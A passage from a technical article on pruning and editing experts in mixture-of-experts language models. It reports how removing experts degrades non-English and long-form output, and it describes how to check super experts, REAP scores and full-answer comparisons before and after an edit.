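Removing half the experts lowered the success rate for website descriptions from 98.2% to 96.8% in English and from 92.6% to 66.0% in other languages. A common fault was beginning in English and continuing in the requested language, as in "This domain adalah". The task exaggerates the gap because the instructions contained the English opening, and copying it is a mistake only when the answer should be in another language. Also, at least 68% of the text used to choose the experts was in English.

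These results are for pruned models, and a safety edit that keeps every expert may do less harm. The test data is private, so other researchers can't repeat the tests on the same examples. But the results show kinds of damage that MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval are poorly suited to detect, since none of them requires writing a long document or answering in another language.

### Checking a model before and after an edit

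The first experts to check before an edit are those with extreme outputs. An editor can run ordinary texts through the model, including their first tokens, and record the largest value each expert's down-projection produces. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three super experts stand out, and excluding them from training leaves 6,141 others to edit. Su and colleagues found the same super experts in the base and chat versions of each model they compared, and on different kinds of text, so an editor doesn't have to repeat this check for every edit.

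Super experts tend to be in early layers, which some methods also edit. One of the three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B is in layer 3, which both MoEEdit and MoTE edit, if the studies number layers the same way. Null-space projection should limit the change to this expert's output on the preservation text. Comparing the expert's largest outputs before and after the edit would show whether it does.

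For the remaining experts, REAP's score is a better guide to importance than frequency alone. The editor should compute it on several kinds of text, because an expert that does little on encyclopedia articles may matter for mathematics. When Ali and colleagues switched from general text to GSM8K problems, about a third of the experts they selected for removal changed, compared with only 4 to 6% when they used a new sample of general text. If the edit will change several experts, disabling them together gives a better idea of the risk than disabling them one at a time.

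A low error in a layer's output isn't enough to show that an expert is safe to change, so the final test has to measure what the whole model can do. When Ali and colleagues removed the experts in OLMoE whose outputs were easiest to imitate, its MMLU score fell by 2.6 to 4.3 points more than with their usual selection.

Perplexity and attention to the first token are quick checks for severe damage after the edit. If both look normal, the next step is to have the original and edited models write full answers to the same prompts under the same settings. The prompts should cover mathematics, programming, long documents and the languages that users need, as well as tasks that require several rounds of tool use if the model will act as an agent.

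The test needs enough prompts to catch rare failures. At the rates Rasymas and Kvedaras measured, 200 email prompts would produce about one runaway answer from the original model and ten from the model with half its experts removed. With only 20 prompts, the editor would expect one from the pruned model and could easily see none.

Comparing answers one by one also reveals changes that don't show up in the average. In the product-sorting task, removing a quarter of the experts lowered the success rate by only 1 percentage point, but 4.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 3.8% from wrong to right.
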